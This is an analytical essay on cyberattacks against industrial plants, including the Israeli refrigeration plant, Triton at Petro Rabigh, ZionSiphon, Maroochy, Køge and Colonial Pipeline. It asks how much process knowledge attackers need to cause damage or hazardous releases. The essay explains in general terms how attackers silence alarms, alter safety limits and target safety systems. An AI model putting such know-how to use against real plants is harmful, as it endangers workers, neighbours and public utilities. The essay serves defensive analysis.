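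Slowik's reading is also an inference. Dragos' 2017 report describes the malware as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too, so the attackers may partly have been testing its components. Or they may have hoped that engineers would refuse to restore power until the relays worked again. The timing fits Slowik's explanation better than a simple trial, but Dragos' summary of his later paper describes the aim only as "possible" physical destruction.

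### An Israeli food plant, May 2026

One morning in May 2026, the office printers at a large Israeli food plant began producing threatening messages. Employees then found malware on the company's computers, and an engineer smelled smoke from the industrial freezers, according to NPR's *A new cold war* (2026). Profero, the Israeli company that handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front in its account, *The War Between Wars*, and says the Iranian state directs the group.

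The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attackers changed only temperature settings, safety limits and alarm limits, and engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, they also erased the controller's record of which wire belonged to which sensor, valve or motor. Engineers spent days tracing every wire in the electrical panel and re-entering the connections, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*.

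The attackers also forced open valves on the newer system, and three of its compressors failed. Compressors are designed to squeeze gas, and liquid hardly compresses, so a compressor that takes in liquid refrigerant can break. The system's relief valves released carbon dioxide into the air, as they should when the pressure is too high. This keeps pipes and vessels from bursting, but it can't keep liquid out of a compressor.

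Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that the replacement compressors were not identical to the old ones, so engineers spent most of a week reworking much of the system and refilling it with gas. NPR says operations stopped for more than a week while the company waited for parts from abroad. If the attack had only changed the settings, the plant would have lost a night's work and some spoiled food, as happened on the older system.

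Profero concludes that the attackers understood the process. In Cooling Post's summary, they ran no malware on the controllers and needed only ordinary settings and "an understanding of thermodynamics". Kaspersky agrees, and says they knew where the safety functions of such systems are weak. Some of the evidence supports this. The attackers changed the safety and alarm limits along with the temperatures, which made the equipment less likely to protect itself or raise an alarm. They also changed the central controller's login, so the operators could not undo the damage. The valve changes are consistent with knowing that liquid can damage a compressor.

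### Would a crude change have done the same?

Omri Segev Moyal, who heads Profero, told NPR that the attackers "tried the simple things" and then bombarded the system with different configurations until they destroyed the compressor. That sounds more like trial and error than careful engineering, since an attacker who knows which change will break a compressor needs to make it only once. Moyal also said that they went very quickly from playing with the system to fully understanding how its configuration worked. They may have started with little knowledge and learned from the plant's reactions, but someone can know how to configure a controller without knowing refrigeration.

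The difference between the two systems fits this account. The attackers made simple changes to the older system, which survived, and changed almost everything on the newer one, which did not. One might expect attackers who understood refrigeration well to break both. But the older system may have survived for other reasons. For example, it may have had older valves that the controller couldn't move, or the attackers may have run out of time.

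The changes Kaspersky lists are also rather indiscriminate. The attackers opened valves in several parts of the system and erased its input and output configuration. Langner argues that an attacker who wants to destroy machines needs working controls, but these attackers wrecked the controls as well. Someone who forced valves open without knowing what the valves did could have sent liquid into the compressors by chance.

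The sources disagree on how the compressors failed. Kaspersky attributes the damage to liquid carbon dioxide, but Moyal told NPR that the compressors "got overused and there was smoke". Both could have contributed, but a compressor that runs too hard with its safety limits changed might burn out without any clever use of thermodynamics.

Later news from France confirms that even simple tampering with refrigeration can do physical damage. Cluley (2026), in *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France*, reports that the October attack on about 700 shops started at least 15 fires, which the first accounts had not mentioned. At that rate, about one fire for every 47 shops, a crude change to one system would usually break nothing, which slightly supports Profero. But shop freezers are different from an industrial plant, and the Israeli attackers could keep making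 changes until something broke.

Moyal thinks AI helped the attackers, because the number of configurations they tried in a short time "wasn't human". An ordinary script can also change settings faster than a person, so the speed doesn't establish that they used AI. The number of attempts does suggest that trial and error played a large part.

Profero saw the evidence first-hand, so its view deserves some weight, although it sells its services to companies that fear such attacks. The attackers very probably wanted to damage the plant and had at least a general idea of how refrigeration works. It is much less clear whether they could have predicted which change would destroy the compressors. A complete, ordered record of the changes might show whether they could, but NPR reports that the attackers destroyed forensic evidence. The attack was probably engineered destruction, but much cruder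 than Stuxnet.

### Preparation and testing

The table compares the four cases. The knowledge entries list what the attackers needed to know to cause the physical effect, though they may have known more.

| Case | Process knowledge | Preparation and testing | Protection to overcome | Damage | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2007 | How a generator stays in step with the grid, and how relays control breakers | A controlled test at a national laboratory | Ordinary protection, which left a gap | One generator | Strong on the physical effect, weak on what attackers can do |
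| Stuxnet | Centrifuge behaviour, plus the layout and protection system at Natanz | Years of development and reported tests on nearly identical machines | A protection system built for the plant, and operators who watched the readings | Perhaps 700 to 1,700 centrifuges | Strong on the code, indirect on the losses, unnamed officials on the rehearsal |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Little for the blackout, more about relays and repair crews for the destructive step | Experience from the 2015 attack, but an error in the relay step | Relays, possible backup relays, and staff | About an hour without power and no reported equipment damage | Good on the order of events, inferred on the intention |
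| Israeli food plant, 2026 | General refrigeration at most, and possibly less | Trial and error on the running plant | Software limits, alarms and operators | Three compressors | One company's investigation, with some conflicting details |

Stuxnet's makers had to test their attack beforehand because it needed to stay hidden. Weiss says it ran for more than a year while the failures looked like normal mechanical ones. A mistake could have exposed the operation, and each experiment on the Iranian machines would have repeated that risk. The makers avoided this by testing on identical centrifuges, but few attackers can get one uranium centrifuge, let alone several to destroy.

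The 2016 attackers had less need for secrecy but little time, since they had to disable the relays before crews restored the power. They could have practised the commands on a relay of their own to see how it reacted, but that would not have revealed that the addresses for this particular station were wrong. Errors about a site may appear only during the attack.

The attackers at the Israeli plant seem to have experimented on the plant itself. Krotofil warns that experimenting on a live process risks setting off alarms, but these attackers had disabled the alerts and were working in the middle of the night. Given the messages on the printers, they also didn't need to keep the attack secret for long. If Moyal's description is right, free access to a running plant let them do without a replica and much of the knowledge they would have needed for a single planned attempt. Trial and error would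 work less well on a process that reacts slowly, or one with a separate safety system that stops it after the first bad change.

Moyal also sees the attack as preparation for others, and told NPR that the group built and practised its methods in Israel before using them more widely. Cluley reports that France has since blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the attack on French supermarkets. The same organisation may well have learned from one attack to the next. The tampering in the French shops was simpler than at the food plant, though, so the later attack shows greater reach but not greater engineering skill.

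The known cases are also an incomplete sample of attempts to break machines. The refrigeration engineers in Israel first expected an ordinary mechanical failure, and the Iranians could have made the same mistake about their centrifuges for far longer. An attacker who broke a compressor without boasting about it might never appear in the statistics. Greenberg counted only three pieces of malware known by 2019 that were designed for physical destruction: Stuxnet, the 2016 malware, and Triton, which targeted a Saudi plant's safety system. The Israeli attack would not add to that count, because the attackers used the controllers' own functions to break the compressors.

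## Can machines be destroyed by attackers who do not understand them?

The attackers at the Israeli food plant may have broken three compressors without knowing which of their changes would do it. That possibility seriously challenges the view that attackers must understand an industrial process to destroy its equipment. Operators sometimes wreck equipment by mistake, even though they know their plants far better than most intruders do, so an intruder might also wreck it by accident.

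### The German steel mill

Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, described an attack on an unnamed steel mill in its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*. The attackers used deceptive emails to get into the mill's office network and from there reached the production networks. Control components and whole installations then failed more and more often, so staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered "massive" damage.

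The BSI's account is less than a page long. It does not give the date, the cost or the parts that broke, and it leaves open who the attackers were and whether they meant to damage anything.

The order of events suggests that the damage may have been a by-product. In the BSI's description, the control system failed first, and the furnace was damaged because people could no longer stop it properly. The description does not indicate that the attackers sent the furnace a command. A spy looking for production secrets could have started the failures by overloading old control devices, since even a scan can disable some of them. The BSI also called the intrusion an "advanced persistent threat" (APT) attack, a term for attacks by well-resourced intruders who usually want information.

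The same BSI report describes an accidental fault that spread between networks in 2013. A command, probably sent while a gas network operator in southern Germany was bringing equipment into service, reached the control networks of Austrian energy companies and circulated there in an endless loop. The sender presumably had not considered that it could affect Austria. Operators had great difficulty keeping the grid stable, but the BSI mentions no broken equipment.

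Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, believed that the attackers damaged the mill on purpose. They pointed to the scale of the damage and to the BSI's statement that the attackers had detailed knowledge of the mill's controls and production processes. They also admitted that they could rule out very few theories, and rated the technical detail in the public information only two out of five.

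The scale of the damage is weak evidence of intent, because a blast furnace can cause a disaster without an attack. Lee and colleagues mention a fatal blast furnace explosion at Port Talbot in Wales in 2001. They worked from a translation that left the type of furnace unclear, but the BSI's word, *Hochofen*, means a blast furnace. These furnaces run continuously and are hard to stop quickly, which makes accidental damage more plausible.

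The BSI's remark about the attackers' knowledge is harder to dismiss. If it is accurate, the steel mill is a poor example of destruction by people who did not understand the plant. However, the BSI did not explain how it knew, and it may have inferred the knowledge partly from how far the intruders got. The remark also doesn't settle what the attackers intended, since a spy interested in steelmaking might have had the same knowledge.

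### A burst main at Køge

A Danish case is better evidence. *The cyber threat against the Danish water sector* (Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) describes an attack in late December 2024, when pro-Russian activists changed the water pressure at a small waterworks near Køge, south of Copenhagen. The pressure first fell, which briefly cut off 450 households. It later rose and burst a pipe, and about 50 households lost their water for several hours.

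Euronews (2025) reports that the interruptions lasted one hour for the 450 households and seven hours for the 50. It also reports at least three burst pipes, while the waterworks reported only one, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The waterworks' figure is probably more reliable, since it comes from the people who repaired the damage and matches the official account.

At three people per household, these interruptions score about 100 on Peterson's measure, which multiplies the number of people affected by the number of days. The attack in Erris, Ireland, scored 960. Breaking a pipe at Køge therefore did roughly a tenth as much harm to customers as the longer interruption in Erris.

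CFCS classifies the attack as destructive but with limited consequences. It thinks the attackers had no particular interest in water and chose this waterworks because its security was weak. A later statement from the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025), attributes the attack to Z-Pentest, a group it links to the Russian state.

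Attackers linked to a state may still lack engineering skill. *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, a December 2025 advisory from CISA and partner agencies, covers Z-Pentest and several similar groups. The agencies write that these groups often misunderstand the processes they attack, and that they want to cause physical damage but cannot predict what their changes will do. The groups look for poorly protected control screens on the internet and alter whatever settings they find.

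This description fits Køge well, because pressure that goes too low and then too high looks like someone trying out settings. The attackers may have hoped for a burst, since most people could guess that high pressure is bad for pipes, but they could hardly have known which pipe would break, or whether any would. Attackers can want damage without engineering it, and Køge is best counted as unplanned damage that the attackers were probably glad to see.

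American prosecutors allege that the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), some of whose members helped to found Z-Pentest, achieved similar results. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, CARR damaged controls at public water systems in several states and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. In November 2024 it allegedly attacked a meat plant in the Los Angeles area. The local broadcaster KESQ reports that the attackers shut off the refrigeration, spoiled more than 2,000 pounds of meat and triggered an ammonia leak that forced people out of the building for more than four hours.

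Officials said the damage at the meat plant was $5,000 or more. That amount is also a threshold in American computer crime law, so the real loss may have been much higher. The published allegations do not explain how the ammonia leak started. Turning off refrigeration takes little knowledge, and the attackers may well not have expected a leak.

Officials have come to take these groups more seriously. In 2024, the American government fact sheet *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity* described their effects as mostly a nuisance, but a physical threat to insecure and badly configured systems. By the end of 2025, CISA and its partners reported that the groups had caused physical damage but no injuries.

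### Damage on restart

An attack can also break equipment after the attackers have left. In a paper that Dragos summarises, on Stuxnet and two later attacks, Slowik argues that a plant can become dangerous when operators restore a process without understanding how attackers have changed it, or even knowing that they have.

The attackers in Ukraine in 2016 apparently tried to produce this situation deliberately, but it could also arise by accident. Suppose an intruder changes 30 values in the heated tank's controller at random, perhaps without knowing what they are for, and the heater stops. The staff find the wrong set point, correct it and restart the tank. They miss a change to the interlock, which now cuts the heater at 600 °C instead of 80 °C. The tank works normally for months, until the heater sticks on and the interlock does not shut it off.

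The damage can also be immediate. If the staff drained the tank during the stoppage and one of the altered values makes it appear full, they may switch on the heater in the empty tank and burn it out.

Restarting a plant is often risky even without an attack. Temperatures and pressures are away from their usual values, some alarms may be off because they always sound during start-up, and customers are waiting. A trustworthy record of the correct settings would help a lot. In the talk reported by The CyberWire, Slowik asked whether plants have a recent, known-good version of their systems to restore from.

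Crude attackers may make this problem worse than careful ones. Someone who understands the tank might change two values, while someone who doesn't might change 200, and the staff have to check them all. The engineers at the Israeli plant spent days on this kind of checking. Still, Slowik's argument rests more on engineering logic than on case evidence, because the best-known attempt to cause damage on restart failed.

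### What makes unplanned damage likely

Crude interference is most dangerous where the process already holds a lot of energy, because the attacker only has to disturb whatever keeps that energy under control. A kilometre of water main 15 centimetres wide holds nearly 18 tonnes of water under pressure, and a blast furnace is full of molten iron and hot gas. To boil the water in the tank, by contrast, an attacker has to run the heater for hours.

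The damage also depends on whether the process can stop safely at once. Switching off the tank's heater is harmless, so an attack that crashes its controller causes only disruption. A blast furnace still needs cooling after it stops, and iron left inside can solidify. Crashing the controls of such a plant may therefore cause serious damage, even if the same attack would only stop a different plant.

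Mechanical protection can prevent much of the damage that attackers might otherwise cause by chance. A relief valve works the same way whether an expert, a vandal or a faulty sensor causes the pressure to rise. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that attackers breached water treatment facilities in five Polish towns in 2025 and in some cases could alter equipment settings. Poland's security agency warned of a risk to the water supply, but Kaspersky's account mentions no burst pipes. Better mechanical protection, stronger pipes or smaller changes to the settings could explain the difference from Køge.

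Software limits are less dependable if an intruder can change them remotely. CISA and its partners report that pro-Russian groups try to alter equipment's upper and lower limits and clear alarms from the operators' screen. An expert does this to disable a particular protection, but a novice who changes every number on the screen may disable it without realising. If staff can change the limits only at the device itself, the novice is more likely to cause a shutdown. The same applies to refrigeration, where American agencies list fire and shorter equipment life among the possible results of tampering.

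Attackers can find a plant with several of these weaknesses by trying many plants. They don't need to recognise it beforehand.

### Luck and large numbers

Those who hold that attackers need process comprehension can reply that attackers who rely on luck cannot choose which plant breaks, when or how badly. According to CISA and its partners, the most common result of the pro-Russian groups' attacks is a temporary loss of view. A government that wanted to disable a particular refinery on the first day of a war would have little use for such attackers.

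Slowik's work gives this reply some support. Plant Engineering's *The most infamous cyber-attacks on industrial systems* reports his view that sophisticated attacks have fallen short mainly because the attackers had an immature understanding of industrial environments. But an industrial environment includes networks and controllers as well as the physical process, and a networking mistake seems to have made the destructive part of the 2016 attack fail.

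The reply is weaker for attackers who do not care where the damage happens. CFCS thinks that those who carry out destructive attacks on Denmark will probably care less about the physical effects than about the attention the attacks attract. A group that wants publicity can try many sites and publicize any damage it causes. CyberScoop reports that CARR and an allied group have claimed hundreds of attacks since 2022, and that CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them juveniles.

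Suppose that a crude attempt damages equipment 1 time in 50. This rate is invented for illustration. The expected number of damaged sites from 200 attempts is

200 × 1/50 = 4

If attackers who do not understand the machines attack 200 plants once each, with a 2 per cent chance of damaging each one, they would damage four plants on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. An expert who attacks one chosen plant with a 50 per cent chance of success would damage only 0.5 plants on average, but would be 25 times as likely to damage that particular plant.

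Understanding the industrial process is therefore nearly essential for destroying a particular machine, but attackers without that understanding may still destroy one they did not choose. The objection disproves the broad claim that such attackers can cause only disruption, but not the narrower claim that they cannot destroy machines reliably.

Nobody knows the real rate. The French supermarket attack caused about one fire for every 47 shops, which happens to be close to the invented figure, but it involved one kind of tampering with similar equipment. The pro-Russian groups' claims are no better a basis for an estimate, because many of their attacks only knocked websites offline, and CISA and its partners say the groups regularly exaggerate or invent successes.

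Attempts at similar sites may also not be independent. If 200 waterworks have the same pump and the same missing valve, the same change might break all of them or none. A 1 in 50 chance of breaking all 200 also gives an average of four, but the attack would usually cause no damage and occasionally cause a national emergency.

The average also doesn't show how much the damage can vary. Four burst pipes like the one at Køge would be a nuisance for a few villages. But if one of the 200 sites were a plant where damage would be disastrous, and the same rate applied there, the attackers would have a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster they had neither planned nor understood. Owners of such plants can't assume they are safe from unskilled attackers, especially if their controls are on the internet.

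## What stands between a cyberattack and a release of hazardous material?

Engineers call the barriers between a fault and an accident, such as the heated tank's alarm and relief valve, independent protection layers. Each should be able to stop the accident on its own, whatever caused the fault and whether or not the other layers work. An attacker who wants to cause a release has to get past all of them, or find a plant that has very few.

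### The usual arithmetic

Imagine a chemical plant with a vessel of toxic gas under pressure. A cooling fault that makes the pressure rise happens about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Three layers can stop it. An alarm prompts an operator to act, which fails 1 time in 10. A safety system shuts the process down, and fails 1 time in 100. A relief valve sends the excess gas to a scrubber, a unit that neutralises it, and this also fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of releases a year is

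0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.000001

or one release per million years. The figures are only illustrative, but safety engineers multiply real ones in much the same way. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so that a broken safety system, for example, makes a stuck relief valve no more likely.

An attack breaks that assumption. The attacker causes the cooling fault, which would otherwise happen by chance once in ten years. If the attacker also silences the alarm and disables the safety system, only the relief valve remains, and 1 attack in 100 causes a release. One such attack every ten years would cause a release every 1,000 years on average, a thousand times the rate the engineers calculated. An attacker who could cause the fault but not tamper with any of the layers would cause a release only 1 time in 100,000.

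A relief valve that works today will probably work tomorrow, so an attacker who tries the same plant 100 times does not get 100 independent 1-in-100 chances of causing a release. Attacks on 100 different plants would come closer to this, and 100 independent chances would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one release. Engineers also size relief valves for the faults they foresaw. An attack that produces a different combination of faults might overwhelm a valve in perfect order, and the figure of 1 in 100 does not account for this possibility.

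### Triton

The best-known attempt to remove one of these layers is the 2017 attack on Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The attackers used malware called Triton (or Trisis), which altered the programs of safety controllers made by Schneider Electric.

The attackers entered the company's network in May, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. They then moved through a server that stored plant data to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. In June they installed an early version of Triton on one controller, and the safety system shut the plant down within minutes. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

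On the evening of 4 August, after the attackers had installed an improved version of their malware, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex. The control room staff could see nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators found the malware on at least six controllers, and the plant stayed down for more than a week. Some of the controllers protected burners and sulphur recovery units, where an accident could cause an explosion or release hydrogen sulphide, a highly toxic gas. E&E News compares the worst case to the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people.

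The attackers' programming mistakes caused the shutdowns, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Each safety controller contains three processors that run the same program and compare results. The security company Midnight Blue (2018) writes that one of these comparisons reportedly failed, and the controllers then went into a safe state. Engineers designed the comparison to catch faulty electronics, but it also caught tampering.

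A simpler protection, the physical key switch on each controller, had already failed. The attackers could change only those controllers whose key someone had left in the programming position. Staff could have blocked this version of the attack by turning the keys back, because nobody can turn a key over a network.

### What the attackers wanted

American prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted to damage the refinery. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, which alleges that he and others designed Triton to disable the safety systems while making them appear normal. These allegations have not been tested at trial. FireEye, which investigated the attack, was more cautious. Paganini (2017), in *Triton Malware Hits Critical Infrastructure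 in Saudi Arabia*, quotes its "moderate confidence" that the attackers shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

Midnight Blue calls the attackers' original intent "speculative" because investigators never recovered the part of the malware that would have acted on the process. It still thinks serious damage was the more likely aim. The attackers had got into the main control system as well as the safety system, and they repeatedly tried to load their own program onto the safety controllers when they could have switched the controllers off.

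A wish to shut down the plant is a weak explanation for the Triton attack on Petro Rabigh. SANS pointed out soon after the discovery that the main control system offers many easier ways to stop a plant. Triton also tried to return a controller to its previous state after an error, which makes little sense if the attackers wanted it to trip. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) does describe a shutdown as the easiest and most likely result of an attack on a safety system. If the system trips for no visible reason, operators stop trusting it and may keep the plant closed while they investigate, which is roughly what happened at Petro Rabigh.

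SANS suggested that Triton was half of a pair. The other half would have used the main control system to push the process into danger while Triton kept the safety system from responding. The arithmetic for the imaginary plant supports this reading. Suppose an attacker disables only the safety system and then waits for an ordinary cooling fault. The chance of a release is

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.0001

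a year, so the attacker would wait 10,000 years on average. With the main control system as well, the attacker could cause the fault and silence the alarm, and the chance rises to 1 in 100 for each attack. But no published account describes the other half, and SANS allowed that the refinery might just have been a place to test Triton.

The attackers may also have had no date in mind. Sources told E&E News that the attackers seemed to want lasting access to the controllers until the right moment, and CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer emergency team, thought such groups might be preparing for contingencies. The attackers could still have wanted to cause damage, since a state may build a weapon long before it decides to use it. The most likely explanation is that they were preparing to cause physical damage and that both shutdowns were accidents.

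The attackers knew a great deal about the safety controllers, including a communication protocol that the manufacturer had never published, but it is harder to tell how well they understood the refinery. The missing part of the malware would have shown whether they also knew which protection to remove, and when. Dragos doubted that an attacker could learn enough about this just by spying on a network. The indictment alleges that they had this knowledge, according to Dark Reading, but it also describes them returning after the August shutdown to look for files on how the refinery had responded. Triton is therefore strong evidence that attackers can take over a safety system, but much weaker evidence that they can use that control to cause a release.

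A working version would still have faced protections that don't run software. FireEye mentions rupture discs (thin plates that burst at a set pressure), physical alarms and emergency procedures. Midnight Blue adds blast dampers and machine parts designed to break first. An attacker would have to know which of these the refinery had and whether they protected against the intended accident.

### ZionSiphon

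Whoever wrote the ZionSiphon malware apparently wanted to poison people through their drinking water. SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* quotes hidden text in the code that begins "Poisoning the population of". The malware was meant to run only at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, where it would raise the chlorine dose and change the pressure in the equipment that removes salt. The security company Darktrace described it in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that a sample first appeared on 29 June 2025, days after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran.

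The malware had no realistic chance of doing this. Its check for an Israeli target was faulty, so it usually deleted itself before reaching the sabotage stage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* explains that fixing this error would not have been enough, because the malware looked for desalination software under names that do not exist, which Dragos thinks a large language model probably made up. To produce a working version, the attackers would need months of research into desalination and their chosen plant, and probably an intrusion there to collect the details.

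The malware was also written to infer what each value in a controller meant from its size, but a value of 50 could be a temperature, a pressure, a pump speed or the number of days since the last service. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* notes that no standard specifies where a controller keeps its chlorine setting, so an attacker needs documents from the plant or earlier reconnaissance. Green and colleagues described this slow matching of labels to equipment in 2017, and the malware's guesswork was an attempt to skip it.

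Even changing the right setting would have run into physical limits. A plant that adds 2 parts per million of chlorine to 10 million US gallons of water a day uses about 76 kilograms of chlorine. Nozomi points out that a pump built for this job can't suddenly deliver 1,000 parts per million. That dose would take about 38 tonnes a day, and few plants of this size are likely to store that much. Water-quality monitors, interlocks and operators could also catch a smaller overdose. However, Nozomi describes a well-designed plant, and a small waterworks with a larger pump and nobody on duty would have less protection.

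The companies that examined ZionSiphon disagree about how much its developers knew. According to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, the settings they chose show an understanding of how to disrupt water treatment, while Dragos finds little or no knowledge of desalination. Dragos seems closer to the truth, since it takes no expertise to know that too much chlorine is harmful. Nozomi suspects that the malware was a mock-up or an unfinished demonstration, partly because it wrote a plain message announcing its own self-destruction, which a real attacker would want to hide. Both Dragos and Nozomi sell protection against industrial malware and might gain from exaggerating the threat, so their dismissal is fairly credible.

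ZionSiphon fits the view that attackers lack process comprehension, but its basic programming mistakes would have made it fail even if the attackers had understood the process. The sample dates from mid-2025, so it is also poor evidence of what AI models can do now. A better model would probably have written code that runs, though the attackers would still have needed the plant's documents.

### Sewage at Maroochy Shire

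Seventeen years before Triton, Vitek Boden, acting alone with a laptop and a radio, caused a release of hazardous material in Maroochy Shire, a coastal district in Queensland, Australia. The district's 142 sewage pumping stations communicated with a central computer by radio, and Boden had supervised the installation of this system for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job the following month.

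Boden then drove around the district with stolen equipment and sent false commands to the pumping stations on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April 2000, according to Abrams and Weiss in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms did not reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. An environmental official said marine life died and a creek turned black.

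The district treated 35 million litres a day, so that volume is only about half an hour's flow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the overflow to 26 March, when the central computer had lost proper control and crews working the pumps by hand could not keep up. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, cleaning and security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than 500,000. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison, and Queensland Judgments (2002) lists a conviction for wilfully causing serious environmental harm.

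Expert witnesses said that whoever sent the commands probably knew the system better than the council's technical staff. Boden had spent two years installing it, and he had the contractor's software and one of the small computers used at the pumping stations. He could also experiment, because staff at first blamed the faults on a poor installation. Outside attackers usually lack this knowledge of the site, these tools and the opportunity to test.

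Most of this knowledge concerned the radio network and the control equipment. It helped Boden get in, impersonate a pumping station and avoid discovery for weeks. Causing the spill was much simpler, since sewage keeps arriving when a pump stops and eventually overflows. He did not need to know anything about chemical reactions or the strength of steel. Maroochy shows that an attacker can cause a hazardous release without detailed process engineering, but not that an attacker can do so without knowing the site.

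A toxic or explosive release from a refinery is harder to cause than the sewage spills at Maroochy. There, pumps kept the sewage in, and the main protections were alarms that Boden could suppress and crews who could not be at every site at once. In a refinery, steel vessels hold the material even when the controls stop, and the safety system normally responds to trouble by shutting the process down. An attacker has to keep the process running, push it beyond its limits and defeat each layer of protection that would intervene. Someone who knew Petro Rabigh as well as Boden knew Maroochy's system could have avoided many of the difficulties that Triton's makers faced, but the rupture discs would still have burst at their rated pressure.

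### How far is this one category?

"Hazardous release" is a reasonable category for recording that something harmful escaped, but it is much less useful as a measure of severity. The spill at Maroochy killed fish and cost several hundred thousand dollars, while a large release of hydrogen sulphide could kill people within minutes. Hazards can differ even within a single waterworks. Water with too much chlorine may take hours to reach people's taps, and a test may detect the problem first, but chlorine gas from a leaking storage tank can reach the neighbours almost at once.

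The category is least useful for judging how much an attacker has to know, which depends mainly on what contains the material once the attacker controls the software. If only a running pump contains it, as with sewage, stopping the pump may be enough to cause a release. A crude attack can also cause one if the protections themselves let the material out, as when relief valves at the Israeli food plant vented carbon dioxide. If strong vessels and mechanical devices contain the material, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the plant or a great deal of luck.

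More dangerous materials usually have stronger protections, because regulators and owners spend more on protecting a refinery than a sewer. This makes the worst releases the hardest to engineer, at least where the protections work. But many food plants use ammonia, which can kill, for refrigeration, and they may have far fewer layers of protection than a refinery. At the meat plant near Los Angeles in 2024, ammonia leaked after attackers allegedly did little more than switch off the refrigeration.

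## Can a shutdown do more harm than destroyed equipment?

Some of the costliest cyberattacks on record halted very large companies, or many companies at once, without damaging their machinery. At a single plant, though, destruction is worse than a simple shutdown, because an attack that wrecks a machine normally stops the plant too.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. A supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told Congress that staff did this to keep the malware out of the OT network, if it was not there already (*Testimony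 of Joseph Blount*, 2021).

Staff were running some local lines by hand within hours, and Colonial began restarting the whole system on the evening of 12 May. The day after the restart, about 70 per cent of petrol stations in North Carolina still had no fuel, along with about half of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia (BOE Report, 2021). Blount acknowledged that panic buying caused some of the shortage.

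The length of the stoppage is much clearer than its cost. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin to the attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a hearing record from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. One senator at the hearing said fuel prices had "skyrocketed", and the national average did reach its highest level since 2014.

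Two economists, Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria, found that the Colonial Pipeline shutdown had little to do with the rise in gasoline prices. Americans were driving more as the pandemic eased, which was pushing prices up anyway. To separate the two causes, the economists compared how daily prices changed in affected and unaffected cities. The University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) reports that the shutdown added 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas, most of it after the pipeline reopened.

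An increase of 4 cents a gallon on the 100 million gallons that Colonial carries daily comes to $4 million a day, and part of what drivers lost went to fuel sellers. But prices don't reflect the harm to drivers who could find no fuel at all. Much of the harm was probably missed work and long searches for an open station.

### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya was malware that looked like ransomware but left its victims no way to recover their data. It spread from an infected update to Ukrainian tax software and reached at least 65 countries. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, it spread through the network in seven minutes. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and needed 13 days to restore its global applications and several weeks to restore everything. Staff had trouble operating cranes and gates at 17 port terminals, but the laboratory's summary doesn't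 mention any broken cranes.

A former Maersk technology chief put the company's loss at $350 million, of which only $30 million went to recovery. The rest was presumably lost business. Other companies reported similar losses, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. FedEx lost $300 million and the biscuit maker Mondelez about $150 million. The drug company Merck lost $300 million in one quarter and expected to lose about as much in the next. It had to stop production and borrow HPV vaccine from an American government stockpile.

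By late 2017, companies had reported losses of about $1.2 billion. The usual estimate for the whole attack is $10 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, a study of what major cyberattacks have cost, traces this figure to a White House estimate that the press repeated until it became standard. He accepts it and dismisses a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from the research organisation Rand as an outlier. The three estimates he keeps lie between $8 billion and $10 billion, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because $8 billion is also the figure he once gave off the cuff at an insurance workshop.

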